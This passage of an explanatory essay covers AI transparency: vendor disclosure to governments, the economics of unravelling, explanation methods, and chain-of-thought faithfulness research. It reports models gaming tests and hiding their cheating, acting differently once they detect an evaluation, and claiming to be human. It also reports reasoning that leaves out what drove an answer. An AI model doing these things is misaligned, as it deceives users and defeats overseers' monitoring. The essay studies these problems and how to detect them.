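Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. Those that took part often declined to answer. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the information for 33 of the 100 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30, in some cases citing trade secrets or security.

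No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores describe models that were current in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Their developers have since released several newer models.

### What vendors tell governments

The index covers large developers, but many organisations buy AI from smaller companies that build products on other developers' models. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, created the AI FactSheet for such purchases. The form has 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public organisations have used it, and the coalition keeps a public registry of completed forms.

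Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3 on four topics, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit.

Vendors answered best on what their systems are for and where they might not work well, with 16 of the 39 forms earning the top score. On training data, 22 forms earned the lowest score, and another ten identified the type of data but gave few specifics. For example, the vendor of a system for reviewing building permits said it had used past project files from municipal departments, but did not say which municipalities. A city would want to know this because permit rules and documents vary from place to place.

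Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, and 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. No form described the vendor's tests well enough to earn the top score, and none reported results on a public dataset. Several vendors instead gave figures that would help sell the product, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". This figure doesn't measure how many errors the reports contain, though it may be what a busy department wants to know.

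Vendors may have had little choice about some gaps in disclosure. A company that builds on a model such as GPT-4 often does not know what data the model's developer used, so it cannot disclose this.

Some buyers used the forms mainly to learn what a product could do for them. One finance specialist said they cared only about how the system solved the problem, not about the programming. Other buyers wanted to judge whether a system was good and safe enough for their agency, but the forms rarely contained enough information for this, and agencies often lacked the expertise to interpret technical answers. Many therefore relied on outside certificates, such as those for information security, which do not cover whether a model is biased or suits a particular task.

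Kuehnert and colleagues still consider the FactSheet useful for starting a conversation. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through a "mandatory human review process". This is vague, but an agency can then ask who the reviewers are and what they check. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the form to trap it, and the two could then work on the problem together.

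Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, but to combine the forms with independent audits, pilots and tests. This seems sensible given the scores. The evidence that the conversations help is weaker. The interviewees came from organisations that had chosen to work with the coalition, and were probably more interested in disclosure than most. The researchers also did not compare purchases made with and without a FactSheet, so they cannot tell whether the conversations led to better decisions.

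A vendor may explain its tests to one city in a meeting, but if nobody updates the form, the next city will find the same vague answer in the registry. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the coalition could help governments share their experiences of products with each other.

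## Why do developers hold information back?

In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, almost every seller will disclose the quality of their product even if no law requires it. Economists call this process *unravelling*. AI developers do withhold information, so at least some of these conditions must not hold for AI.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of closed boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The seller cannot get away with lying, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer expects exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer expects an empty box. The seller therefore does best by stating the true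 number, even as a monopolist whose customers will never return.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them. Buyers in the model assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he discloses everything.

### Five developers

Suppose five developers each sell an AI system, and the systems are worth 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 to buyers. Buyers know these five values but not which system has which value, so they pay what they expect a system to be worth. Disclosure is free, and buyers can check what is disclosed.

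If nobody discloses, buyers pay the average, 50, for every system. The developer of the best system would gain 40 by disclosing, so that developer discloses. The other four systems are worth only 40 on average, so buyers now pay 40 for a system whose developer is silent. That gives the developer of the next-best system a reason to disclose, and so on.

| Round | Systems whose developers are still silent | Price of a silent developer's system | Best silent developer's gain from disclosing |
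|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 10, 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

By the fifth round only the worst developer is silent, and buyers can infer exactly what its system is worth.

Now suppose that disclosure costs each developer 15, say in staff time and legal advice. The gains in the first three rounds still exceed the cost. In the fourth round, the developer with a system worth 30 would gain only 10 by disclosing, so it stays silent, as does the developer with the worst system. Buyers pay 20 for either system. This outcome is stable because buyers are right about which developers stay silent, as Milgrom's model requires.

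However, it is not the only stable outcome. If buyers assume that every silent developer has the worst system, they pay only 10 for a silent developer's system. The developer with a system worth 30 then prefers to disclose, since it keeps 15 after costs. This makes the buyers' assumption correct. How much developers disclose can therefore depend on how suspicious buyers are to begin with.

### Claims that are hard to check

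Grossman's argument works for apples and diamonds because anyone can count or weigh them. He contrasts them with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify.

Many claims about AI are like the doctor's. One of the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues studied told American local governments that its system had "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city cannot repeat a test it has not seen. It could count the errors after buying the system, but somebody would have to know the right answers, and the vendor could object that the city's questions were unusually hard. A vendor with a much worse system could make the same claim. If buyers ignore all such claims, the better vendor gains nothing from making an honest one.

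Grossman suggests warranties for products like these. A car maker that cannot prove its cars are well built can still promise to pay if one breaks down, and a full warranty protects the buyer whatever the quality of the car. An AI vendor could offer a city a refund for every building permit its software misreads. But Grossman assumes that customers cannot affect the chance of failure. Some vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' study stressed that performance depends heavily on the customer's data, prompts and use of the system. A vendor that offered a full warranty would have to pay for its customers' mistakes as well as its own, so warranties probably suit only narrow, well-defined tasks.

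### Competitors and lawsuits

The vendors whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed also worried that competitors would read what they disclosed to governments, because American public-records laws let anyone request those documents. They were especially reluctant to describe how they write prompts or adapt other companies' models. One said of its methods, "that's our edge". Small firms, which often have no legal department to advise them on what is safe to disclose, worried most.

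One vendor said that, in its experience, companies that share more get better opportunities with state and local governments, which is the incentive that drives unravelling. But the vendor also warned that anything it wrote could go "right into your competitor's hands".

Legal risk is another reason to withhold information. If a developer lists the books in its training data, it may give the books' authors the evidence they need to sue. Keeping the list private makes a lawsuit harder to start, whether or not the developer did anything wrong. Developers also go to court to resist disclosure, as xAI did when it challenged a California law on training data.

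These motives do not explain every gap. A vendor can report how often its system makes mistakes without revealing how the system works, yet most vendors in the study reported no performance results. Some may not have run any tests, and others may have disliked the results. Either reason is harder to admit than protecting trade secrets, so what vendors say in interviews is weak evidence of how much each motive matters.

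### Buyers who do not assume the worst

Unravelling also depends on buyers being suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for more accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. If unravelling were complete, only senders with a 1 would stay silent, and receivers would always treat silence as a 1.

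Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Both sides also reported what they expected of each other. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to guess generously, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed numbers unless they got repeated feedback.

People who use AI products seldom get such feedback. A chatbot subscriber may never learn what the developer left out. Businesses that buy AI repeatedly have more chances to learn, which may be one reason the companies that sell mainly to them disclose more.

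Receivers also had an easier task in the game than in real life, because they knew that the sender had seen a number. Milgrom's buyers have a similar advantage, since they can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". With AI, outsiders often cannot tell whether the information exists. If a vendor leaves a question about the underlying model's training data blank, buyers cannot tell whether it does not know the answer or would rather not say. Buyers who assume that every blank answer hides something will be unfair to vendors that do not know, but excusing every blank rewards vendors that withhold.

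Buyers' limited attention can also lead developers to hold information back. Milgrom considers buyers who can take in only a few of the salesman's many facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and sceptical buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst fact they heard. A less sceptical buyer who reads a developer's ten best results from fifty tests may assume they are typical. A developer can also overwhelm such buyers with complexity.

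### What a good developer gains

Even if buyers understand a disclosure, it may not bring the developer much new business. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Life Gives You AI*, using an experiment based on the "market for lemons", an economic theory about markets where buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones ("lemons"). Each of their 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a photograph showed skin cancer. For each one, they could rely on their own judgement or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and lemons about 15%.

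The researchers made three, six or nine of the ten systems lemons, without telling participants how many. Some participants received no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy score for each system, which was only partly reliable because a third of the lemons had high scores. Another group, which faced nine lemons, saw enough information to identify the one good system with certainty.

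Participants without information overestimated the number of lemons (bad systems) when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates hardly improved, even though they learned after every decision whether it had been correct. Withholding information therefore protected bad systems in markets that had many of them.

The accuracy scores helped participants avoid lemons. With three lemons, participants who saw the scores got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten than those who saw nothing. With six lemons, they got about 0.8 more right, and with nine they did not clearly improve. But the scores did not lead people to delegate more often. Even participants who could identify the good system with certainty delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although most would have done better by delegating all of them.

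This suggests that a good developer can win customers from worse competitors by disclosing, but disclosure may do less to persuade people who prefer their own judgement. If there are few such competitors, the gain may not cover the cost of disclosing. Erlei and colleagues did not test unravelling, because they decided what participants saw and kept the price fixed. No seller had chosen to withhold information, so participants had no reason to suspect a seller of hiding something.

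### The trust penalty for disclosing AI use

In the simple model, the developer of a good system never loses customers by being honest about it. But in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people who disclosed that they had used AI in their work were trusted less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports that different wordings did not prevent this, and that it happened even when disclosure was mandatory or people already knew about the use of AI.

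The tasks ranged from communication to data analysis and art, and the people who disclosed included supervisors, subordinates and professors. The penalty was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to legitimacy, or whether people regard using AI as a proper way to do the work. News organisations may face the same problem with their readers. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) note in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* that researchers know little about how the amount of detail in a disclosure affects readers' trust.

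Silence is risky as well. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI*, Schilke and Reimann write that trust falls further if somebody else exposes the use of AI than if the user discloses it. Whether silence is the better choice depends on the chance of exposure. For example, if exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, a person who cares only about trust does better by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below one half.

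These results apply most directly to deployers and individual users, such as a bank that uses AI to write letters or a designer who uses it to make a logo. They do not show that a developer loses trust by publishing its training data or error rates. Customers of an AI company already know that it sells AI, so disclosing this would hardly surprise them. The effect on developers is probably indirect. A bank that fears its customers' reaction may prefer a product that does not label its output as AI-generated, and a developer that wants the bank's business may leave the label out. The loss of trust from disclosing AI use may fade as AI becomes more common, though Schilke and Reimann consider this uncertain.

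### Good reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy protects people other than the developer. Publishing the exact prompts that got past a developer's filters for weapons questions helps people who want to build weapons. Training data can include medical details or private messages, and releasing the data would spread them further. Even confirming that a dataset contains a particular person's record can cause harm. If the dataset comes from an HIV clinic, the confirmation probably reveals that person's diagnosis.

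Intellectual property deserves some protection too. Grossman cites the economist Joseph Schumpeter's argument that the prospect of a temporary monopoly encourages companies to innovate. If competitors could copy an expensive method from a datasheet, fewer companies would pay to develop one. Such a method may be a small vendor's only advantage over a large competitor.

But one developer's good reason for secrecy can protect others that have none. Suppose the developer of the system worth 90 has a trade secret so valuable that it will never disclose, while disclosure still costs the others 15. If the developers of the two least valuable systems also stay silent, the three undisclosed systems are worth about 43 on average. The developer of the system worth 50 would keep only 35 after disclosing, so it stays silent too, and the average rises to 45. Only the developer of the system worth 70 still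 discloses. Buyers now pay 45 for the worst system because they cannot tell it from the best.

A developer can often protect a secret without withholding everything related to it. It can publish how often its filters fail without publishing the prompts that defeat them, and it can describe the kinds of people in its data without releasing their records. It can show sensitive details to an auditor who promises to keep them confidential. The GovAI Coalition already restricts access to some of its FactSheets. This makes them harder for competitors to read, but the public then has to rely on the few people with access.

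## How can an AI system disclose information about itself?

When a developer withholds information, people may still learn something from the system itself. A credit-scoring program can output its reasons for refusing credit, and a chatbot can answer when someone asks whether it is human. But someone has to build these disclosures, and how they build them determines how much the system can reveal.

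### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a bank's system starts every applicant at 20 points. It adds one point for each £1,000 of annual income and three for each year of credit history, and subtracts ten for each missed payment. The bank lends to anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant who earns £30,000, has two years of credit history and has missed one payment scores 46, so the bank refuses the loan.

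A *feature attribution* estimates how much each input contributed to a result. It needs something to compare the applicant with, such as a typical successful applicant, who scores 79 in this example.

| Input | Refused applicant | Typical successful applicant | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £35,000 | 5 |
| Credit history | 2 years | 8 years | 18 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 10 |

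This attribution ranks the short credit history first, but the ranking depends on which successful applicant the refused applicant is compared with. Another successful applicant might earn £50,000 and have four years of credit history with no missed payments. Compared with that person, the refused applicant loses 20 points on income and only 6 on credit history.

Inputs can also interact. Suppose the system gives a bonus of ten points to people who have at least five years of credit history and no missed payments. The refused applicant fails both conditions, so it is unclear which input lost the bonus. A common solution is the *Shapley value*, from game theory. It is calculated by changing the refused applicant's inputs to the typical applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging each input's effect across the orders. In this case, the bonus is split equally, so credit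 history accounts for 23 lost points and the missed payment for 15.

Anyone could work out this bank's score by hand, but a neural network may have billions of weights. Attribution tools therefore often estimate each input's contribution by altering the inputs and recording how the result changes. Some researchers instead analyse a simpler model trained to imitate the network. Others use the network's *attention* weights, which control how strongly it draws on each part of the input, to map which parts mattered. Mei and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether such maps explain how a network works.

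A *counterfactual* describes a change that would have led to a different result. Without the bonus rule, the refused applicant needs 14 more points. Either an income of £44,000 or seven years of credit history would be enough. Without the missed payment, the score would be only 56, but with an income of £34,000 as well, it would reach 60. The bank can find these counterfactuals by running altered applications through the system, even if nobody understands how the system works inside.

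A counterfactual gives the applicant something to aim for, but there are usually many to choose from, and the bank decides which to show. Few people could act on one that requires them to earn £14,000 more. Mei and colleagues point out that counterfactuals can also expose discrimination, for example if changing only an applicant's ethnicity would reverse the decision. However, somebody has to test that change, and the test would not detect discrimination by a system that relied on a postcode closely linked to ethnicity.

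Both methods describe how the system scores people, not what makes people repay. Past borrowers with long credit histories may have repaid more often because they were older and had steadier jobs. If so, the applicant could improve the score by keeping an account open for five more years without becoming more reliable. Mei and colleagues say that explanations that do not reflect causes are useful to experts but of "dubious honesty" to users. That criticism seems too harsh for the table above, which correctly describes the bank's arithmetic, but it is fair when a tool presents a mere correlation as the reason for a decision.

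### Learning to explain from Frogger players

Most people explain their decisions in sentences instead of points. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) built a system that explains moves this way in the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. An earlier paper, *Rationalization* (2017), had proposed explaining a program's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior", but it used partly artificial training sentences. For the 2019 system, Ehsan and colleagues collected explanations from people.

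1. Sixty people played a modified version of the game. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds while the player explained the move aloud.
2. Software transcribed the explanations, and the players corrected the text. This produced more than 2,000 moves with explanations.
3. The researchers converted each game position into a sequence of symbols that recorded the objects on the board, the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives.
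4. They trained a neural network of a kind common in machine translation. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the symbols into numbers, and another part, the decoder, uses these to generate a sentence word by word. Training adjusted the network until its sentences resembled the players' explanations.
5. For a new position and move, the network could then generate a rationale such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

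The training compares the network's sentences with what players said, never with the calculations of a program that plays the game. Such a program may choose a move simply because it has the highest expected reward in a table of numbers. The method therefore trains the system to sound like a person explaining a move. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationales do not necessarily reveal how the program decided, and that the method gives up accuracy for speed. They suggest adding more technical explanations where people need them.

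The researchers built two versions of the network. One received only the 7-by-7 area around the frog and generated short rationales about immediate dangers. The other received the whole board and generated longer ones that seemed to involve planning.

In the first user study, 128 people watched videos of five moves. Each move came with a generated rationale, one picked at random from the players' explanations, and one that three researchers had chosen as the best human explanation. Participants rated whether each rationale gave them confidence in the character's ability, looked human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The generated rationales scored better than the random ones on all four questions, but worse than the best human ones.

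In the second study, 65 people compared the two versions of the network. Of these, 48 chose the longer rationales as giving them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the shorter ones. Most also preferred the longer style for a robot that had just made a mistake.

Neither study measured whether the rationales were true. The moves in the videos came from human players, so the network generated reasons for moves that no AI had chosen. Some participants judged a rationale by whether they would have given the same reasons themselves. The studies are good evidence that the rationales were plausible, but the extra confidence the rationales produced is not evidence of how well an agent plays. The studies also did not test whether rationales help people do anything better, which *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) set out to measure.

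### What language models write about their answers

A language model can generate both an answer and an explanation, without a separate translation network. Suppose a bank clerk asks a chatbot whether to approve a loan, and then asks why. The model generates the explanation as a likely continuation of the conversation so far, including its own answer. The explanation does not have to match the calculation that produced the answer, and it cannot affect the answer because it comes afterward.

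A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The model then uses the trace as part of its input, so if it adds up an applicant's points there, the total can determine its recommendation. A trace may therefore be more informative than an explanation written after the answer, although it does not necessarily contain the real reasons.

Users often see only a summary of the trace. In 2024, for example, OpenAI hid the original traces of o1, its first reasoning model, and showed users model-generated summaries. Summaries are easier to read than pages of rough working. They also make it harder for competitors to train models on the traces, so the commercial motives for withholding information also apply to system disclosure.

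Summarizing a trace can remove further information. Suppose that, in its trace, the system calculates that the applicant has 46 points, then discusses the applicant's postcode, and finally recommends a refusal. A summary that mentioned only the points would be accurate, but the clerk would not find out about the postcode. Outside researchers who find a gap in the summarized reasoning cannot tell whether it was in the original trace or whether the summary introduced it.

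### Models that report their own misconduct

A model can break its instructions or take a shortcut and still produce an answer that looks correct, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training models to report such behaviour. After the main answer, the model generates a *confession*, a separate report on whether it complied with its instructions and policies.

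OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, most of GPT-5's training in the experiment was on ordinary tasks. In a quarter of cases, the model performed a task and was then trained on its confession instead of the task. The confession and the answer earned separate rewards, so a model that cheated could still earn a reward for admitting it. If admitting a shortcut reduced the reward for the answer, training would teach the model to hide shortcuts.

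OpenAI calls the method an early proof of concept. A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compares it with monitoring a model's reasoning traces and describes the comparisons as preliminary.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning traces. A confession is useful because it gives a person something to check. A report that nothing went wrong is much weaker evidence, because a model that conceals its cheating would report the same thing.

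### Translating internal activity into text

Reasoning traces may become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. One alternative is to examine a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an output.

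Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that translates activations into text. It uses three copies of a language model:

1. The first copy processes some text, and the researchers record one of its activations.
2. The second copy receives this activation and generates a description in words.
3. The third copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.

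Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, and a description that omits too much will make the reconstruction worse. The Frogger network, by contrast, only had to match what people said. Still, a good reconstruction does not prove that every sentence in the description is true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even interpretable, although the descriptions became more informative during training.

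Anthropic has used the tool to look for signs that a model has identified a situation as a test, because such a model might behave differently in real use. The tool's descriptions contained these signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while writing code, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned a test in its own text.

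In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. AI auditing agents then tried to identify the motivation without seeing the training data that produced it. Even with the tool, they succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it.

The descriptions can also be wrong. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text the model had processed, but the text did not contain it. Researchers can catch this kind of mistake by checking the text, but a false description of the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so applying it to every word of a long conversation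 would take too much computation.

Anthropic is developing other tools of this kind, such as the *Jacobian lens*, which identifies concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a more reliable version in *Circuits Updates*. In December 2026, Lindsey judged that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms had been difficult to achieve. Anthropic already bases some of its product monitors on such tools, but its researchers do not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

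Ordinary users rarely see this output. Outsiders can apply the tools to a closed model only if the developer gives them access to its activations. Otherwise, they depend on what the developer chooses to publish. Anthropic has released the code and trained versions of the translation tool for several open models, which outsiders can examine.

### Saying that it is an AI

The simplest thing a system can disclose is that it is an AI, which requires no insight into how it produces its answers. Some laws already require companies to make sure users know this. *Disclosure By Design*, by researchers at AISI and the University of Southampton, argues that a system should always disclose it when somebody directly asks. Users could then find out even if a company left an "AI assistant" label off its website, or during a telephone call, where there is no screen to display one. Under the proposed rule,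 a chatbot could still play a starship captain or a girlfriend, but would have to step out of the role if the user asked whether it was human.

The researchers tested six systems in text, using 20 versions of the question and 35 sets of instructions. They ran each combination ten times, which gave 7,000 answers per system. They counted only a clear statement as disclosure, not an evasive answer such as "Nah, I don't really 'identify' as anything".

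| Type of instruction | What the instructions told the system | How often it disclosed that it was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Be a helpful assistant | Nearly 100%, except for Hume's EVI, which disclosed much less often |
| Role-play | Be a named person, such as Jane, aged 20 | Under 50% for most systems |
| Immersive | Be that person and never break character | Lower still |
| Adversarial | Be that person and never admit to being an AI | Below 1.5% for every system |

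The role-play result is worrying because nobody told the systems to hide anything. A company that gives its customer-service chatbot a human name and personality could suppress disclosure by accident. The researchers also added the instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked" for two of the systems, OpenAI's GPT-4o and EVI. Disclosure still remained below 25% under the adversarial instructions.

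When the same two systems were tested by voice, GPT-4o disclosed more often than it did in text, while EVI showed no consistent pattern. The tests used only English, with one question per conversation.

For *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., 2026), the AISI researchers then gave 784 people in 49 countries imaginary conversations in five languages and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. People asked directly in only 31% of the 3,152 responses. In others, they asked personal questions such as "Are you married?" or requested a video call, and 37% of responses contained no explicit test of the other party. A system that discloses only when somebody asks directly would therefore fail to inform many people who are unsure.

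Models often failed to disclose even when asked directly. Researchers tested 17 text models and six speech models in roles such as a bank's customer-service agent. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% in text and from 10% to 57% in speech. Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed 92% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 86%, but the older GPT-4o did so only 13% of the time. Question wording accounted for more of the variation in the results than the choice of model, so a test with a few standard questions could easily be misleading.

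Four models were tested in both text and speech, and their disclosure rates were 1 to 10 percentage points lower in speech. This differs from the earlier result for GPT-4o, but the spoken and written questions in *RealityTest* were not the same, so the effect of voice remains unclear. Instructions had a much clearer effect. When the researchers told the three best text models and the three best speech models never to say they were AI, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%.

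The professional role a model is given also affects how often it discloses that it is an AI. In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert Persona LLMs*, models in the role of a financial adviser did so 60.1% of the time, compared with 24.1% for a neurosurgeon. Giving models explicit permission to disclose raised the rate from 23.7% to 65.8%, which suggests that many failures come from models following the instruction to play a role. But in *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne found that seven of eight flagship models claimed to be human when the task rewarded it, even without being instructed to.

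*Disclosure By Design* recommends training models to disclose that they are AI when asked, and adding filters that detect the question and prevent an evasive answer. The researchers also considered a standard "safe word" that would make any system disclose that it is an AI. They rejected it because many people would not know the word, and attackers could train a model to ignore that specific phrase. They acknowledge that honest answers cannot help people who never think to ask, such as parents who receive a ransom call in a cloned version of their child's voice.

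## Do a model's stated reasons match its real ones?

When a chatbot claims to be human, the company that runs it knows the claim is false, but nobody has a record of why a language model produced a particular answer. Researchers therefore test a model's stated reasons indirectly, usually by changing the model's input and checking whether its answers change as they would if those reasons were the real ones.

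### Convincing reasons and true ones

A stated reason is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticize researchers for often confusing the two. If a bank's system rejects an applicant because of their postcode but gives a short credit history as the reason, that reason is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction of whether someone will reoffend, along with an explanation. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge takes it for the model's real reasoning and the decision has legal consequences.

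Asking people whether a rationale is good measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. Raters can judge only whether the reason sounds sensible, which counts against faithful explanations of bad decisions. If the bank's system did rely on the postcode, raters would probably give a low score to a rationale that cited it.

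Measuring whether people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't show whether the explanation matches the model's real reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random ordinary words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make fewer mistakes, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

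Many researchers nevertheless treat reasoning traces as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used traces also presented them as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI the figure was 16 of 42.

Several methods check for unfaithful explanations without relying on human opinion. One assumes that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions about similar inputs. If the bank refuses two almost identical applicants, and its system's explanation cites income for one and credit history for the other, at least one explanation is suspect. Another method, called *erasure*, deletes the parts of the input that an explanation marks as most important. If the decision stays the same, the explanation was probably wrong.

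Researchers can also tamper with a reasoning trace to test whether the model's answer depends on it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite serious damage to the trace, the model probably did not depend on the trace's content. The degree of dependence varied substantially between tasks.

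These methods are better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones. One contradiction is enough to discredit an explanation, but confirming that a model's explanations are always consistent would mean checking an enormous number of inputs.

### The hint test

The most widely used test plants a reason that the researchers know about, and then checks whether the model's explanation mentions it:

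1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option. In these cases the hint probably made the difference.
4. Count how many of the rationales or traces in these cases acknowledge the hint.

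Suppose the answer switches to the hinted option 80 times and the trace acknowledges the hint in 30 of those cases. The faithfulness rate is then 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

This figure is probably too low. Models do not always give the same answer when asked twice, and a model that switched to the hinted answer by chance had no influence from the hint to acknowledge. Suppose each question has four options, and another 20 answers switched to one of the two options that were neither original nor hinted. That is ten per option, so about ten of the 80 switches to the hinted option were probably chance as well. If all 30 acknowledgements came from the remaining 70 switches, the corrected rate is 30 out of 70, or 43%.

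The correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. The evaluators took 52 science questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered wrongly and asked them again without a hint. The model got 16 right. So when a hint points to the correct answer, chance switches will tend to land on the hinted option. If 30 of the 80 switches in the example would have happened anyway, the rate rises to 30 out of 50, or 60%. Researchers could report 37.5%, 43% or 60% for the same traces, depending on what they assume about chance switches.

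### What hint tests have found

According to Young, Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts in 2023, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the position of the right answers. These biases systematically influenced the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention them.

Those models are long out of date and were not trained to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to do so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used six kinds of hint and questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When hints had influenced their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it,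 so a long, detailed trace is not necessarily more faithful. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, using 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer and 53.9% for those that relied on the user's opinion.

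A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their output. A simpler possibility is that a final answer is a short write-up that leaves out most of the trace. Either way, someone who read only the answers would usually not have learned about the hint.

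Differences between these studies are hard to interpret because the results depend partly on how researchers classify acknowledgements and word the hints. Researchers usually use another language model to decide whether a vague remark in a trace counts as an acknowledgement. Young found that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 60% faithful about one type of hint and 0% about another, but METR found that such results were sensitive to the details of how the hints were presented.

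How often a model acknowledges a hint can also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. In a study of 445 logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Part of the gap may arise because it is hard to define what counts as using a helpful hint, since a model that receives one may also reach the answer by its own reasoning.

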